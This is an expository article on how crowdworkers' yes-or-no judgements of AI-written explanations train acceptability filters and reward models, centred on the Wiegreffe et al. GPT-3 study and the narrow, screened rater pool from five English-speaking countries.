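# Whose judgements of explanation quality train AI models: crowdworkers from Western, English-speaking countries and the limits of their verdicts

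## What an acceptability judgement is and why it matters who makes it

An AI system that answers a question can also explain its answer. An explanation in ordinary sentences, whether written by a person or a model, is called a free-text explanation. Some programs instead highlight the words in a text that most influenced a decision. A free-text explanation can include facts from outside the question, and anyone can read it. These explanations vary a lot in quality, and automatic scores match human opinion of them poorly, so researchers ask people to judge them.

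An acceptability judgement is one rater's yes-or-no answer to whether an explanation is acceptable. A developer can use a few thousand of these judgements to train an acceptability model, which predicts whether people will accept a new explanation. The model can then be used as a filter to choose among several candidate explanations. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter of this kind for explanations from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

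Wiegreffe and colleagues used crowdworkers as raters. On a crowdwork marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a researcher posts thousands of small tasks, sets conditions on who may take them, and pays a few cents for each. The rater pool is everyone who could have taken the task under those conditions. Nothing guarantees that this pool matches the target population, the people whose acceptance the model's makers want to predict. Wiegreffe and colleagues admitted workers from only five English-speaking countries, although "what people will accept" sounds like a claim about people in general.

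### What the rater sees

For questions about daily life, Wiegreffe and colleagues showed each rater a question, the answer the dataset counts as correct (the gold label) and five explanations of that answer. Raters ticked every explanation they believed would "adequately explain the answer", or none, and an empty box counted as a no. Three raters voted on each explanation. In the first rounds, raters took a median of 35 to 39 seconds per screen of five, or seven to eight seconds per explanation.

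The instructions limit what a rater's "yes" can mean. Raters had to treat the gold label as right even if they disagreed with it, and they never saw the dataset's wrong answers. The researchers had found that they themselves struggled to judge an explanation when they disputed the answer. Raters also had to overlook small grammatical mistakes and accept an explanation if any part of it was sufficient, even if the rest rambled. Beyond these rules and some worked examples, raters decided for themselves what "acceptable" meant.

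### Acceptable is not the same as true, faithful or useful

Raters take the answer as given, so they can accept a good-sounding reason for a wrong answer. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) points out that people easily produce such reasons. In a separate task, Wiegreffe and colleagues had raters score explanations for several qualities. The rank correlation with acceptability was 0.17 for factuality and 0.31 for grammar, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Noise in the votes lowers such figures, so they don't show that raters ignore facts, but they do show that an acceptability vote can't establish whether an explanation is true.

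An explanation is faithful if it reports how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and noted that either can occur without the other. An acceptability judgement is a yes-or-no rating of plausibility. Faithfulness hardly arises in the GPT-3 study, because the researchers gave the model the gold label and had it explain that. When they let GPT-3 answer the commonsense questions itself, it got 50.8% right. Its explanations of the gold label averaged the same acceptability score, 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen that answer.

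Raters could not have detected unfaithfulness, since they see only text. Specialists also have trouble because they cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and rely on proxies that give varying results, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. A user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows how misleading impressions can be. Participants saw answers from one AI model and said whether the accompanying explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached them. They said yes to 83% of explanations that a different model had written afterwards, and to 56.5% of the first model's own working text. That working text may not be faithful either, but it did come from the model that gave the answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations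 with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because a plausible explanation convinces people whether or not the model was right.

An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers answer a question, read a model's explanation and answer again. An explanation counted as useful only if the workers' majority answer went from wrong to right. About 18% passed on one set of questions and 15% on another. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still sound. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the early twentieth century. The explanation wrongly dated the movement to the late 1600s but still led people to the right answer.

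More recent studies find that explanations that make a good impression sometimes help people in practice and sometimes don't, so a high rating is not a measurement of usefulness. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Palod and colleagues found that one-sided explanations written after the fact raised acceptance of the AI's correct answers from 60% to 74% but did not help people reject wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers went from 54% to 58%, a rise too small to mean much with 25 participants per condition. By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and found that the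 explanations people rated highest for clarity and trust also helped most, with 72.5% of answers correct against 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's prediction.

### Who would accept the Black Friday explanation?

One question in the GPT-3 study is what people sometimes do when they find a good deal. The options are to race cars, murder each other, believe in god, fight each other or fear death. The gold label is "fight each other". The explanation is roughly that malls sometimes hold sales, for instance on Black Friday, that the items may be in short supply, and that people trying to buy the same one can end up in altercations. The researchers wrote this explanation themselves as a sample for GPT-3 to imitate. No crowdworker voted on it, so we can only imagine how raters would respond.

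An American who has seen news footage of shoppers grappling over cheap televisions would probably accept the explanation at once. But that reader is filling in facts the text leaves out, namely that Black Friday is the day after Thanksgiving, that shops cut prices sharply, and that crowds wait for the doors to open. Explanations rarely state such background. Tan observes that everyday explanations are necessarily incomplete, because people do not set out every step from first principles.

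A reader who has never heard of Black Friday might still follow the explanation, since the day is only an example and the mechanism (many buyers, few items) is in plain words. But this reader has to take "a good deal" to mean a shop discount rather than, say, a price won by haggling, and believe that scarcity makes adults fight. Someone used to queues, or to shopkeepers who decide who gets the last item, could understand the explanation and still reasonably feel that a step is missing and answer no.

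There is some evidence that people prefer explanations that feel familiar. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants gave reasons for preferring some explanations of algorithmic decisions to others, and they favoured those they could readily accept from prior knowledge or beliefs. This appeared mainly when the decision required little specialist knowledge, which is also true of questions about shopping. The study looked at individuals, so applying its finding to whole societies is an inference.

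### Two readings of a yes

Suppose the American ticks the box and the other reader leaves it empty. Whether either of them has made a mistake depends on what ticking the box means.

On the audience reading, a yes means that the explanation satisfied a particular reader with particular knowledge. The best argument for this view is that everyday explanations have gaps, so they succeed only with readers who can fill them. Wiegreffe and colleagues lean this way when they let raters interpret the "relevance" of new information for themselves, citing psychologists for whom an explanation is good only so far as people find it satisfying. Differences between groups are then informative, and an average over two groups that disagree may describe neither. The votes also have to come from the target population, and from more than a few of its members.

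On the quality reading, a rater's yes is evidence of a property of the explanation itself, though raters can misjudge it. Some faults do seem to be there whoever is reading. Tan quotes a crowdsourced explanation that defends the claim that some bikers are on a stone road by arguing that the presence of spectators implies a bike competition. That argument does not support the claim in any country, and a rater who accepts it in seven seconds has probably made a mistake. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a field that has moved from treating disagreement as noise towards treating it as information, but it still classes sloppy work, ambiguity and missing information as noise. Someone who holds the quality reading would recruit careful raters, give them a written standard, and combine their votes so that errors cancel. The raters' nationality would matter only where it affects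 their competence.

The two readings differ most when the rater has never heard of Black Friday. On the quality reading, this rater lacks information, and the remedy is to supply it or find another rater. On the audience reading, the rater's "no" is what the researcher needed to learn, because users who lack the information will also say no.

Philosophers of science have a related dispute about how explanation depends on the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes a mild claim, that audiences differ in what they want explained, from a strong one, that even when the question is fully specified, whether a given reason counts as an explanation depends on the audience. The mild claim is compatible with traditional theories and covers part of the Black Friday case. Scarcity may explain why shoppers fight rather than race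 cars, but it does less to explain why they fight rather than queue. Raters who never see the other options have to choose a contrast themselves. They might disagree less if the question specified one, though how much less is unknown.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) base practical advice on a similar distinction in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation surveys raters' own beliefs, while prescriptive annotation has raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines. To show the difference, they split 60 people into three groups who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

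| What the group received | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| A question about personal feeling | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 0.78 |
| A question about criteria, with only a short definition | 0.15 |

Without detailed guidelines, the wording of the question made little difference, and people fell back on their own views. The acceptability task had brief instructions, so it looks most like the last row, although it concerned explanation quality rather than hate speech. Its raters disagreed a lot too. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.34 for the commonsense questions, and the three raters split on about half of the roughly 6,200 explanations. The researchers nonetheless merged the votes on each explanation into a single aggregated label and dropped raters whose votes markedly lowered agreement. The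 way they collected the votes mostly fits the audience reading, but the way they processed them fits the quality reading. Röttger and colleagues warn against mixing the two approaches, because the resulting data neither survey a range of beliefs nor consistently encode one.

Who judges would still matter under a detailed standard, because someone has to write the guidelines, and that person may or may not know about Black Friday. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a prescriptive standard overlooks minority beliefs. For a model presented as predicting whether people will accept an explanation, the audience reading is the relevant one. A claim that the filter picks better explanations would need the quality reading and an argument that these raters can recognise quality.

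### The concern as its authors put it

Wiegreffe and colleagues raise the problem themselves in their ethics statement. They write that their model of acceptability rests on the combined judgements of crowdworkers from "primarily Western, English-speaking countries", and that such judgements "may vary significantly among different population groups". The second claim is a conjecture, because they ran no comparison between populations and cite no study that did. Their only check with new raters tested whether the filter had overfitted to particular individuals.

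Most psychology samples come from societies that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of research subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. They found that these subjects were often outliers in domains such as visual perception, fairness and moral reasoning. This makes the conjecture about explanations reasonable but doesn't establish it, because rating a written explanation is a different kind of task.

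According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the inventors of the term "WEIRD" meant it to make researchers think about generalising, and warned against using it as a scientific category. The label "non-WEIRD" gives little information about the people it covers. Raters in Lagos and Osaka may well disagree about the Black Friday explanation, and a study that pooled them could miss the difference.

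Henrich and colleagues allow that a narrow sample can sometimes represent humanity, if there is good evidence that the trait varies little between populations or, more roughly, if the sample is near the middle of the human range. Wiegreffe and colleagues offer no evidence of either for acceptability judgements.

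## From crowd votes to a trained filter

Wiegreffe and colleagues' 2021 study used GPT-3, which is long out of date, but it is still a good example because it documents the whole process of turning people's votes into an acceptability model. The researchers went through this process twice, with two English datasets. CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about daily life. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, each with a gold label of "true", "false" or "neither", depending on whether the second sentence follows from the first. In one SNLI pair, a dog carries an object in the snow in the first sentence and is asleep in its dog house in the second. The gold label is "false", and GPT-3's explanation was that a dog cannot carry something while asleep.

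### Voting instead of writing

Researchers had usually paid crowdworkers to write explanations and then trained models to imitate them. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations. Human annotators had produced more than 90% of them, and all but one were in English. The crowdworkers' explanations were often bad. To explain why applying for a job results in being employed, one crowdworker wrote "being employed applying for job". When given crowdsourced explanations as examples, GPT-3 copied their flaws, including a recurring phrase about rivers that flow "trough" valleys.

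Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore wrote 115 explanations for GPT-3 to imitate. Raters then preferred GPT-3's explanations to those in CoS-E, the dataset with the job example, by 78.9% to 7.2%, with the rest tied. They were about evenly split between GPT-3's explanations and those in ECQA, a later dataset meant to fix the faults of CoS-E. They preferred the crowdsourced explanations for SNLI, in e-SNLI, to GPT-3's by 49.6% to 40.7%. GPT-3 could evidently write acceptable explanations some of the time, but it could not reliably identify which ones people would accept, so crowdworkers judged them.

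Votes are quick and cheap. Raters earned 20 cents for a screen of five explanations, so all the votes used to train and tune one filter cost about $600 in pay. Researchers can also combine several votes on one explanation and compare raters. This is harder with written explanations, because two good explanations of the same answer may have few words in common.

The switch also meant that crowdworkers set the standard for explanations instead of writing them. They could apply that standard only to explanations GPT-3 generated, which followed the style of examples from a few researchers at American institutions. A rater who wanted a different kind of explanation could reject all five candidates but could not write a better one.

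### Five candidates and a fixed answer

For each new question, GPT-3 received 8 to 24 worked examples, followed by the question and its gold label, and then wrote an explanation. It produced one explanation greedily, taking the most probable next word or word fragment at every step, and four more by sampling, drawing each one at random in proportion to its probability.

Greedy explanations were better on average. For CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted 46.3% of them, against 25.1% of the sampled ones. But the sampled explanations differ from each other, and for 79.5% of the questions all three raters accepted at least one of the five explanations. The corresponding figures for SNLI were 31.5%, 11.3% and 51.2%. A filter that could find the good explanation would therefore do much better than always using the greedy one.

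GPT-3 had to explain the gold label, and raters had to accept it, so that disputes about the answer would not affect the ratings. Some earlier researchers had instead rated explanations only for questions their model answered correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues thought this might make the explanations look better than they were. With the answer fixed, they could use a random sample of questions.

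The drawback is that the filter has learned which explanations people accept when they assume the answer is right. A working system has no gold label, so it would have to use its own answer instead. If that answer was wrong, the filter would select the most acceptable justification for it. Wiegreffe and colleagues themselves advised against using GPT-3's explanations in real products.

### From three votes to one label

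The study covered 1,241 CommonsenseQA questions and 1,250 SNLI items. Each had five explanations, and three raters voted on each explanation, for a total of about 37,000 votes. The researchers set aside 250 items from each dataset for testing and a smaller set for tuning. The table counts explanations by the number of raters who accepted them. "Split" means the three raters disagreed, and the last row shows the results from a second group of raters who judged the SNLI test explanations again.

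| Explanations | 0 yes | 1 yes | 2 yes | 3 yes | Total | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, training | 932 | 1,078 | 1,194 | 1,296 | 4,500 | 50.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, test | 298 | 227 | 328 | 397 | 1,250 | 44.4% |
| SNLI, training | 2,372 | 805 | 621 | 702 | 4,500 | 31.7% |
| SNLI, test | 678 | 225 | 166 | 181 | 1,250 | 31.3% |
| SNLI, test, new raters | 666 | 234 | 179 | 171 | 1,250 | 33.0% |

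In the training data, raters split on 2,272 of 4,500 CommonsenseQA explanations and 1,426 of 4,500 SNLI explanations. Much of their agreement on SNLI was about bad explanations, since every rater rejected 2,372 of them.

Krippendorff's alpha puts these splits on a common scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When three raters split, two of the three pairs disagree. Raters split on 50.5% of the CommonsenseQA cases, so the observed disagreement is two thirds of that, or about 0.337. They said yes 54.5% of the time, so two random votes would differ with a probability of about 0.496. Alpha is then 1 − 0.337/0.496, or about 0.32.

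Wiegreffe and colleagues report two conflicting sets of alphas. Their agreement table gives 0.32 for the CommonsenseQA votes used in training and tuning and 0.40 for the test votes. The corresponding SNLI values are 0.51 and 0.50. A footnote instead gives 0.34 for CommonsenseQA, the figure given earlier, and 0.39 for SNLI. The table is more trustworthy because its values can be reproduced from the vote counts. Pooling all the CommonsenseQA votes also gives the footnote's 0.34, but nothing in the counts gives 0.39 for SNLI.

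To train the filter, the researchers labelled an explanation acceptable if at least two of its three raters had accepted it. For CommonsenseQA, this produced 2,490 acceptable explanations and 2,010 unacceptable ones. One rater had dissented on 48% of the acceptable explanations and 54% of the unacceptable ones. Because the label is the same for a 2–1 vote as for a 3–0 vote, it does not record these dissenting votes, which made up 2,272 of the 13,500 cast.

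The label also omits who cast the losing votes. Suppose one rater rejected every explanation that relied on American shopping habits, while another occasionally ticked the wrong box in a hurry. Both would appear in the training data only as losing votes. Researchers could use the individual votes to tell a consistent minority view from carelessness, but the filter is trained only on the aggregated labels.

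For testing, the researchers counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters had accepted it. They reasoned that a system with many users should offer an explanation that is "unambiguously acceptable". They trained on the looser rule because it produced a better filter and more balanced data, as only 28.8% of the CommonsenseQA training explanations had three yes votes. An explanation with two yes votes therefore counts as acceptable in training but not in testing.

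Requiring three people to agree is a modest standard, though, because an explanation that one reader in five would reject still has about an even chance of getting all three votes.

### How well the filter chose

The researchers fine-tuned two existing language models, T5-Large and T0-3B, by continuing their training on the new data. Each input contained the question, the gold label and one explanation, followed by "Is this explanation good or bad?" The model's probability for "acceptable" served as the score. The filter scored each of the five candidates separately and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers put all five explanations of a question in the same set, either training or test, so the filter was never tested on a question from its training data.

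The main alternative to a trained filter was to choose the candidate with the highest probability under GPT-3, usually the greedy one, which requires no votes. The table shows how often each method returned an explanation that all three raters had accepted. The trained filters are all versions of T0-3B, the better of the two models, and their figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | SNLI, new raters |
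|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-3's own probability | 52.0% | 32.0% | 31.6% |
| Filter given only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% | 27.8% |
| Filter trained on one vote per explanation | 57.4% | 38.5% | 36.2% |
| Filter trained on the aggregated label | 59.9% | 38.7% | 35.0% |
| Ceiling | 82.0% | 52.4% | 46.4% |

The ceiling is below 100% because for some questions none of the five candidates won three votes. (For CommonsenseQA it is slightly higher here than the 79.5% that the paper gives elsewhere.)

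The filter beat choosing explanations by GPT-3's own probability by 7.9 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.7 on SNLI, a net gain of about 20 and 17 questions out of the 250 test questions in each dataset. The two methods chose different explanations for 124 of the CommonsenseQA questions, so many of the filter's changes either made no difference to the verdict or cancelled out.

In one example where the filter's change did help, the question asked where to find an auditorium with only a single person speaking. The gold label is "university campus". GPT-3's most probable explanation described an auditorium as a large room for lectures but didn't mention a university. The filter selected one that said auditoriums are found on campuses and host lectures, which all three raters had accepted.

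The strict test rule greatly lowers the headline figure. If two yes votes are enough, the same filter succeeds on 85.8% of CommonsenseQA questions, against 79.6% for GPT-3's own probability and 57.9% for a random choice. The methods rank in the same order under both rules, but a reader who saw only "86% acceptable" would judge the same model very differently from one who saw only "60% acceptable".

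A filter trained on a single randomly chosen vote per explanation did almost as well as one trained on all three votes. Wiegreffe and colleagues doubted that the improvement justified collecting three times as many annotations.

### What the filter seems to have learned

In the separate study of individual qualities, raters judged 250 explanations from each of five sources, two GPT-3 and three crowdsourced. Grammar had the highest correlation with acceptability (0.31), followed by generality, meaning whether a rater could judge the statement's truth without more information (0.25), and support for the label (0.22). Whether the explanation said anything new had a correlation of only 0.05. Taken at face value, these results suggest that raters cared more about grammar than about new information.

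That reading calls for caution. CoS-E had by far the worst grammar and the lowest acceptability of the five sources, so part of the grammar correlation probably reflects the difference between CoS-E and the other four. GPT-3's greedy explanations were nearly all grammatical, so grammar can explain little about why people accepted some of them and not others. Raters also disagreed about whether an explanation contained new information, with alphas close to zero for GPT-3's explanations, which would lower the correlation between new information and acceptability.

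The filter's choices, however, show that it did more than check grammar. On 156 CommonsenseQA questions, raters scored both GPT-3's greedy explanation and the filter's choice on the same −1 to 1 scale as before. The filter's choices scored much higher on new information (0.7 against 0.1) and support for the label (0.9 against 0.5), but somewhat lower on grammar (0.8 against 1.0). Among candidates that were all fairly fluent, the filter tended to prefer those that added information.

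Still, a good part of the filter's success did not depend on the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained versions that received only the explanation, without the question or answer. On CommonsenseQA, this version of T0-3B found a unanimously accepted explanation 47.3% of the time, which is 57% of the full filter's gain over a random choice. On SNLI the share was about two thirds. An explanation often repeats words from its question, so these versions had some information about the question. But they could not check whether the explanation fitted it, and they must have relied on features of the text alone, perhaps its fluency, length or general plausibility.

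If a filter relies on whether a text looks like a good explanation, it will reproduce its raters' taste in explanatory prose, which could differ between populations even where people agree on the facts.

### Seven new raters

A model can learn the habits of particular annotators instead of the task. This was a risk here because only 34 people cast the votes used to train and tune the CommonsenseQA filter, and only 14 cast those for the SNLI filter. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore asked seven people who had not taken part in any of their earlier tasks to judge the SNLI test explanations again.

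The filter chose a unanimously accepted explanation 35.0% of the time by the new raters' votes, down from 38.7%. Most of that drop occurred because the new raters unanimously accepted fewer explanations, which lowered the highest possible score. The filter reached about three quarters of that maximum both times. But its lead over GPT-3's own probability shrank from 6.7 points to 3.4, or about eight questions. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks acceptable explanations above unacceptable ones across the whole test set, rose slightly from 47.6 to 49.5.

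The result is decent evidence that the filter had not merely memorised the preferences of 14 people, but it is not evidence about other populations, because the new raters came from the same marketplace under the same recruitment rules and followed the same instructions. They said yes 29.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the first group. Two samples from one rater pool should be similar whether or not people elsewhere judge explanations differently.

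The check also covered only SNLI, where the answer to a question such as whether a sleeping dog can carry something depends little on where the reader lives. CommonsenseQA would have been a harder test because it includes questions about shopping and other customs, but no second group judged it.

The code repository *few shot explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) contains GPT-3's explanations, the crowd's acceptability judgements and the trained filters. Other researchers could therefore collect votes on the same explanations in another country and compare the results with the original judgements.

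### Reward models and AI judges

Few developers today would train a separate filter for explanations, because reward models do a similar job for all kinds of text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The model trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and learns to give each response a numerical score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is about 73%.

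Developers use the scores to train language models by reinforcement learning, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes. They also use the scores for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates several responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, the same method as in the 2021 pipeline.

The formula depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions. A reward model trained this way can therefore rank five explanations, but it has no built-in threshold for an acceptable one. Most people might reject even the explanation it ranks first.

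Benchmarks for reward models look much like the old test. Malik and colleagues mostly have the model pick the one right response out of four, so chance is 25%, and the best model in their results scored 84.1. They chose tasks with defensible right answers, such as mathematics and factual accuracy, partly because people's preferences are subjective. Their benchmark therefore fits the quality reading described earlier, and a high score on it doesn't measure how well a model predicts what an audience will accept. *RMGAP* (2026) comes closer to the audience reading by stating a preference in the prompt and testing whether the reward model ranks the response that fits that preference above all the others.

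The human share of the training data has also changed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models on 26 million preference pairs. One of these models has the top score on *RewardBench 2*. People checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled others using those human verdicts as examples. A second stage then selected and labelled tens of millions more pairs with no human involvement. A few people's judgements can therefore indirectly influence a very large dataset.

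Where people still do all the labelling, developers may remove disagreement before training begins. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements for each of about 40,000 pairs, from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They kept the three judgements that agreed most with each other, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. They report agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and credit this partly to the filtering. The pool of annotators was far wider than in 2021, but a minority view had even less chance of reaching the model, because the procedure deleted it as an outlier instead of letting the majority outvote it.

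Developers can also skip the training and ask a general language model to judge explanations directly. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) used GPT-4o as an evaluator alongside two humans. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of explanations for predictions made from tables of data with the average ratings of 48 people recruited online. The overall rank correlation was 0.69. For single qualities it ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for how far an explanation helps people act, though each of those figures is based on only four explanations. *XAI-Arena* recommends using such judges to supplement human evaluation, not replace it.

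Other comparisons of AI and human judgements have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), none of three AI judges' scores correlated significantly with the results of a user study of free-text explanations. The highest correlation was a moderate 0.50, with a p-value of 0.10. Those figures imply only about a dozen data points, too few to rule out a real relationship. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) reports much closer agreement. Three AI judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human verdict on 92% to 93% of 60 explanations of forecasts.

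However, the human verdict in that comparison was a majority vote, so a judge could score 100% and still contradict everyone who was outvoted. AI judges may also agree with each other more than the people they stand in for do. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several AI judges assessed 24 explanations of software failures. The AI judges were almost unanimous on the criteria about causes and remedies, while the people agreed less. The people did not reach a unanimous verdict on the brevity of any explanation.

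## Choosing and screening the raters

Wiegreffe and colleagues chose the few dozen raters behind the GPT-3 filters in stages. They admitted workers from five countries, kept those with a long and nearly perfect record, tested them, and had a rule for removing raters who disagreed too much with the rest. Each step had a sensible purpose but could also change whose judgement the filters learned.

### Five countries as a test of English

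Raters had to be in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. Wiegreffe and colleagues used location as a stand-in for competence in English, and they concede that this is a broad assumption and probably not the best one. Raters did need to understand English well, because someone who misreads the word "altercations" misunderstands the explanation they are judging, and nobody can detect the mistake from the box they tick.

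Country of residence is a crude measure of how well someone knows English. The rule excluded fluent speakers in India, Nigeria, Singapore and Ireland, and it admitted residents of the five countries however little English they spoke. Raters also had to pass an exam in English, which tests reading more directly. The country rule reliably controlled only where the raters lived, which would be useful only for a product meant for those five countries.

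The researchers answered that their colleagues had opened tasks to more countries and often still found that over 90% of their workers were in the US or Canada, because Mechanical Turk's pay structure worked best there. The researchers give no data, but the best public figures make the claim plausible. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (2018), Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis posted a short survey on the platform every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and received answers from 39,461 workers. About 75% were in the US and 1.1% in Canada. The US share changed with the time of day, from about 45% at 10 a.m. UTC to about 90% at midnight UTC, which is early evening in New York. Researchers who post a small task at the end of an American working day will get mostly Americans, even if they open the task to other countries.

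The same survey weakens the answer as a defence of the rule, though. Indian workers made up 16% of the respondents, but they took the survey more readily than others did, so Difallah and colleagues put their true share at 10% to 14%. They also estimated that the platform had at least 100,000 workers, so at least 10,000 of them were in India. A study that needed a few dozen raters could probably have found them by recruiting there specifically, even if an open call would have brought in few. The five-country rule would exclude a little under a quarter of the survey's respondents, most of them in India, the only large non-Western group on the platform.

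### A long and nearly spotless record

On Mechanical Turk, the person who posted a task could approve or reject each completed task. Wiegreffe and colleagues required raters to have more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They also excluded anyone on a block list from their earlier studies. These conditions guard against fraud and carelessness. At half a minute per task, 5,000 tasks take over 40 hours, and few people who click at random would maintain that approval rate for so long.

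A threshold of 5,000 tasks excludes newcomers and occasional workers. Difallah and colleagues found that half of the platform's workers left within 12 to 18 months, and that a small minority took part far more often than everyone else. The threshold favours that minority, many of whom presumably treated the platform as a job. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes this kind of worker from experience. She came to rely on the platform full-time after an illness forced her to work from home, and she writes that its flexible work appealed to single parents, carers and people with disabilities who had trouble getting ordinary jobs. People in that position are an unusual sample even of Americans, and nobody knows whether they judge explanations differently.

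The approval rate also depends on luck. A worker with 5,000 approved tasks drops to 98% after about 100 rejections, so one employer who rejects a large batch can end that worker's eligibility. Kauffman, who became an organiser with the worker-run advocacy group Turkopticon, lists mass rejections among the problems her group dealt with. She also mentions suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on workers who shared an internet address, including members of the same household.

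The rate may also partly measure conformity. Employers who check answers against the majority will tend to reject workers who judge differently, and over thousands of tasks this would leave fewer people with unusual judgement. This is an inference, and there are no figures on how often it happened.

### An exam marked against the researchers' own answers

Workers who met the location and track-record requirements then took an exam, for which they earned $2.25. It had three screens in the same format as the study of individual qualities, with up to 18 questions in all. Among other things, candidates judged whether any new information in an explanation was relevant to justifying the answer.

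Seventeen people took the first exam. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared the candidates' answers with their own. Scores ranged from 5 to 14 out of 18, with a median of 11. At first the researchers decided case by case who should pass. They then noticed that a pass mark of 11 would have selected nearly the same people, and used it from then on. For SNLI, raters also had to score at least 7 out of 8 on an exam about that task.

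An exam is a good way to catch raters who misunderstand the task, especially for SNLI, which depends on a technical idea of when one sentence follows from another. A rater who doesn't understand this idea can't judge whether an explanation supports the label "neither".

The general exam is harder to defend as a pure test of understanding. Even the best candidate in the first group differed from the researchers on four questions, and the researchers call some of the questions challenging and ambiguous. Candidates lost a mark if they understood "relevant" differently from the researchers, who deliberately let each rater decide what the word meant in the study itself.

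The marking key and the pass mark are documented, but it is an inference that the exam favoured people who think about explanations as the researchers do. The same researchers wrote the 115 explanations that GPT-3 imitated. If the inference is right, raters chosen for agreeing with the researchers were judging text modelled on the researchers' own writing.

But the selection can't have been very strict. A candidate could pass while disagreeing with the researchers on seven questions, and the raters who passed still disagreed with each other about roughly half of the CommonsenseQA explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues could have shown how much the exam mattered by having some of the failed candidates rate the explanations too, but they report no such comparison.

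### Removing the raters who disagree

Screening continued after the exam. Wiegreffe and colleagues timed the raters with a hidden script and monitored Krippendorff's alpha. If a rater worked unreasonably fast, or if alpha rose substantially without that rater's votes, the researchers discarded the votes and had other people judge the same items.

The timing rule is easy to justify, since nobody can read five explanations in two seconds. The agreement rule also catches random clicking, because random votes lower alpha, but a consistent minority view lowers it just as much.

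Suppose three raters judge 100 explanations. Two of them always agree, accepting 50 and rejecting 50. The third agrees with them except on 20 explanations that depend on American customs, which they accept and the third rejects. Observed disagreement is two thirds of 20%, or 0.133, and the disagreement expected by chance is about 0.49, so alpha is 0.73. Now suppose the third rater's 20 disagreements are instead mistakes made in haste, ten wrong acceptances and ten wrong rejections. Expected disagreement is then about 0.50, and alpha is again 0.73. In both cases, replacing the third rater with someone who always agrees with the other two raises alpha to 1.

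A researcher who looks only at alpha therefore can't tell a careless rater from a thoughtful dissenter. If the raters are meant to represent an audience, removing the dissenter deletes information that the researcher was paying to collect.

Because of this rule, the alphas given earlier cover only the votes that remained after any removals, so agreement among everyone who passed the exam may have been lower. Wiegreffe and colleagues do not say how many raters they removed, so there may have been no effect or a considerable one.

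### Fourteen people and 15,000 votes

The table shows how many people remained to vote. Each screen, consisting of one question or sentence pair with its candidate explanations, went to three raters.

| Votes | Screens completed | Raters | Median per rater | Mean per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, training and tuning | 2,973 | 34 | 70 | 87.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, test | 750 | 17 | 32 | 44.1 |
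| SNLI, training and tuning | 3,000 | 14 | 128.5 | 214.3 |
| SNLI, test | 750 | 11 | 26 | 68.1 |
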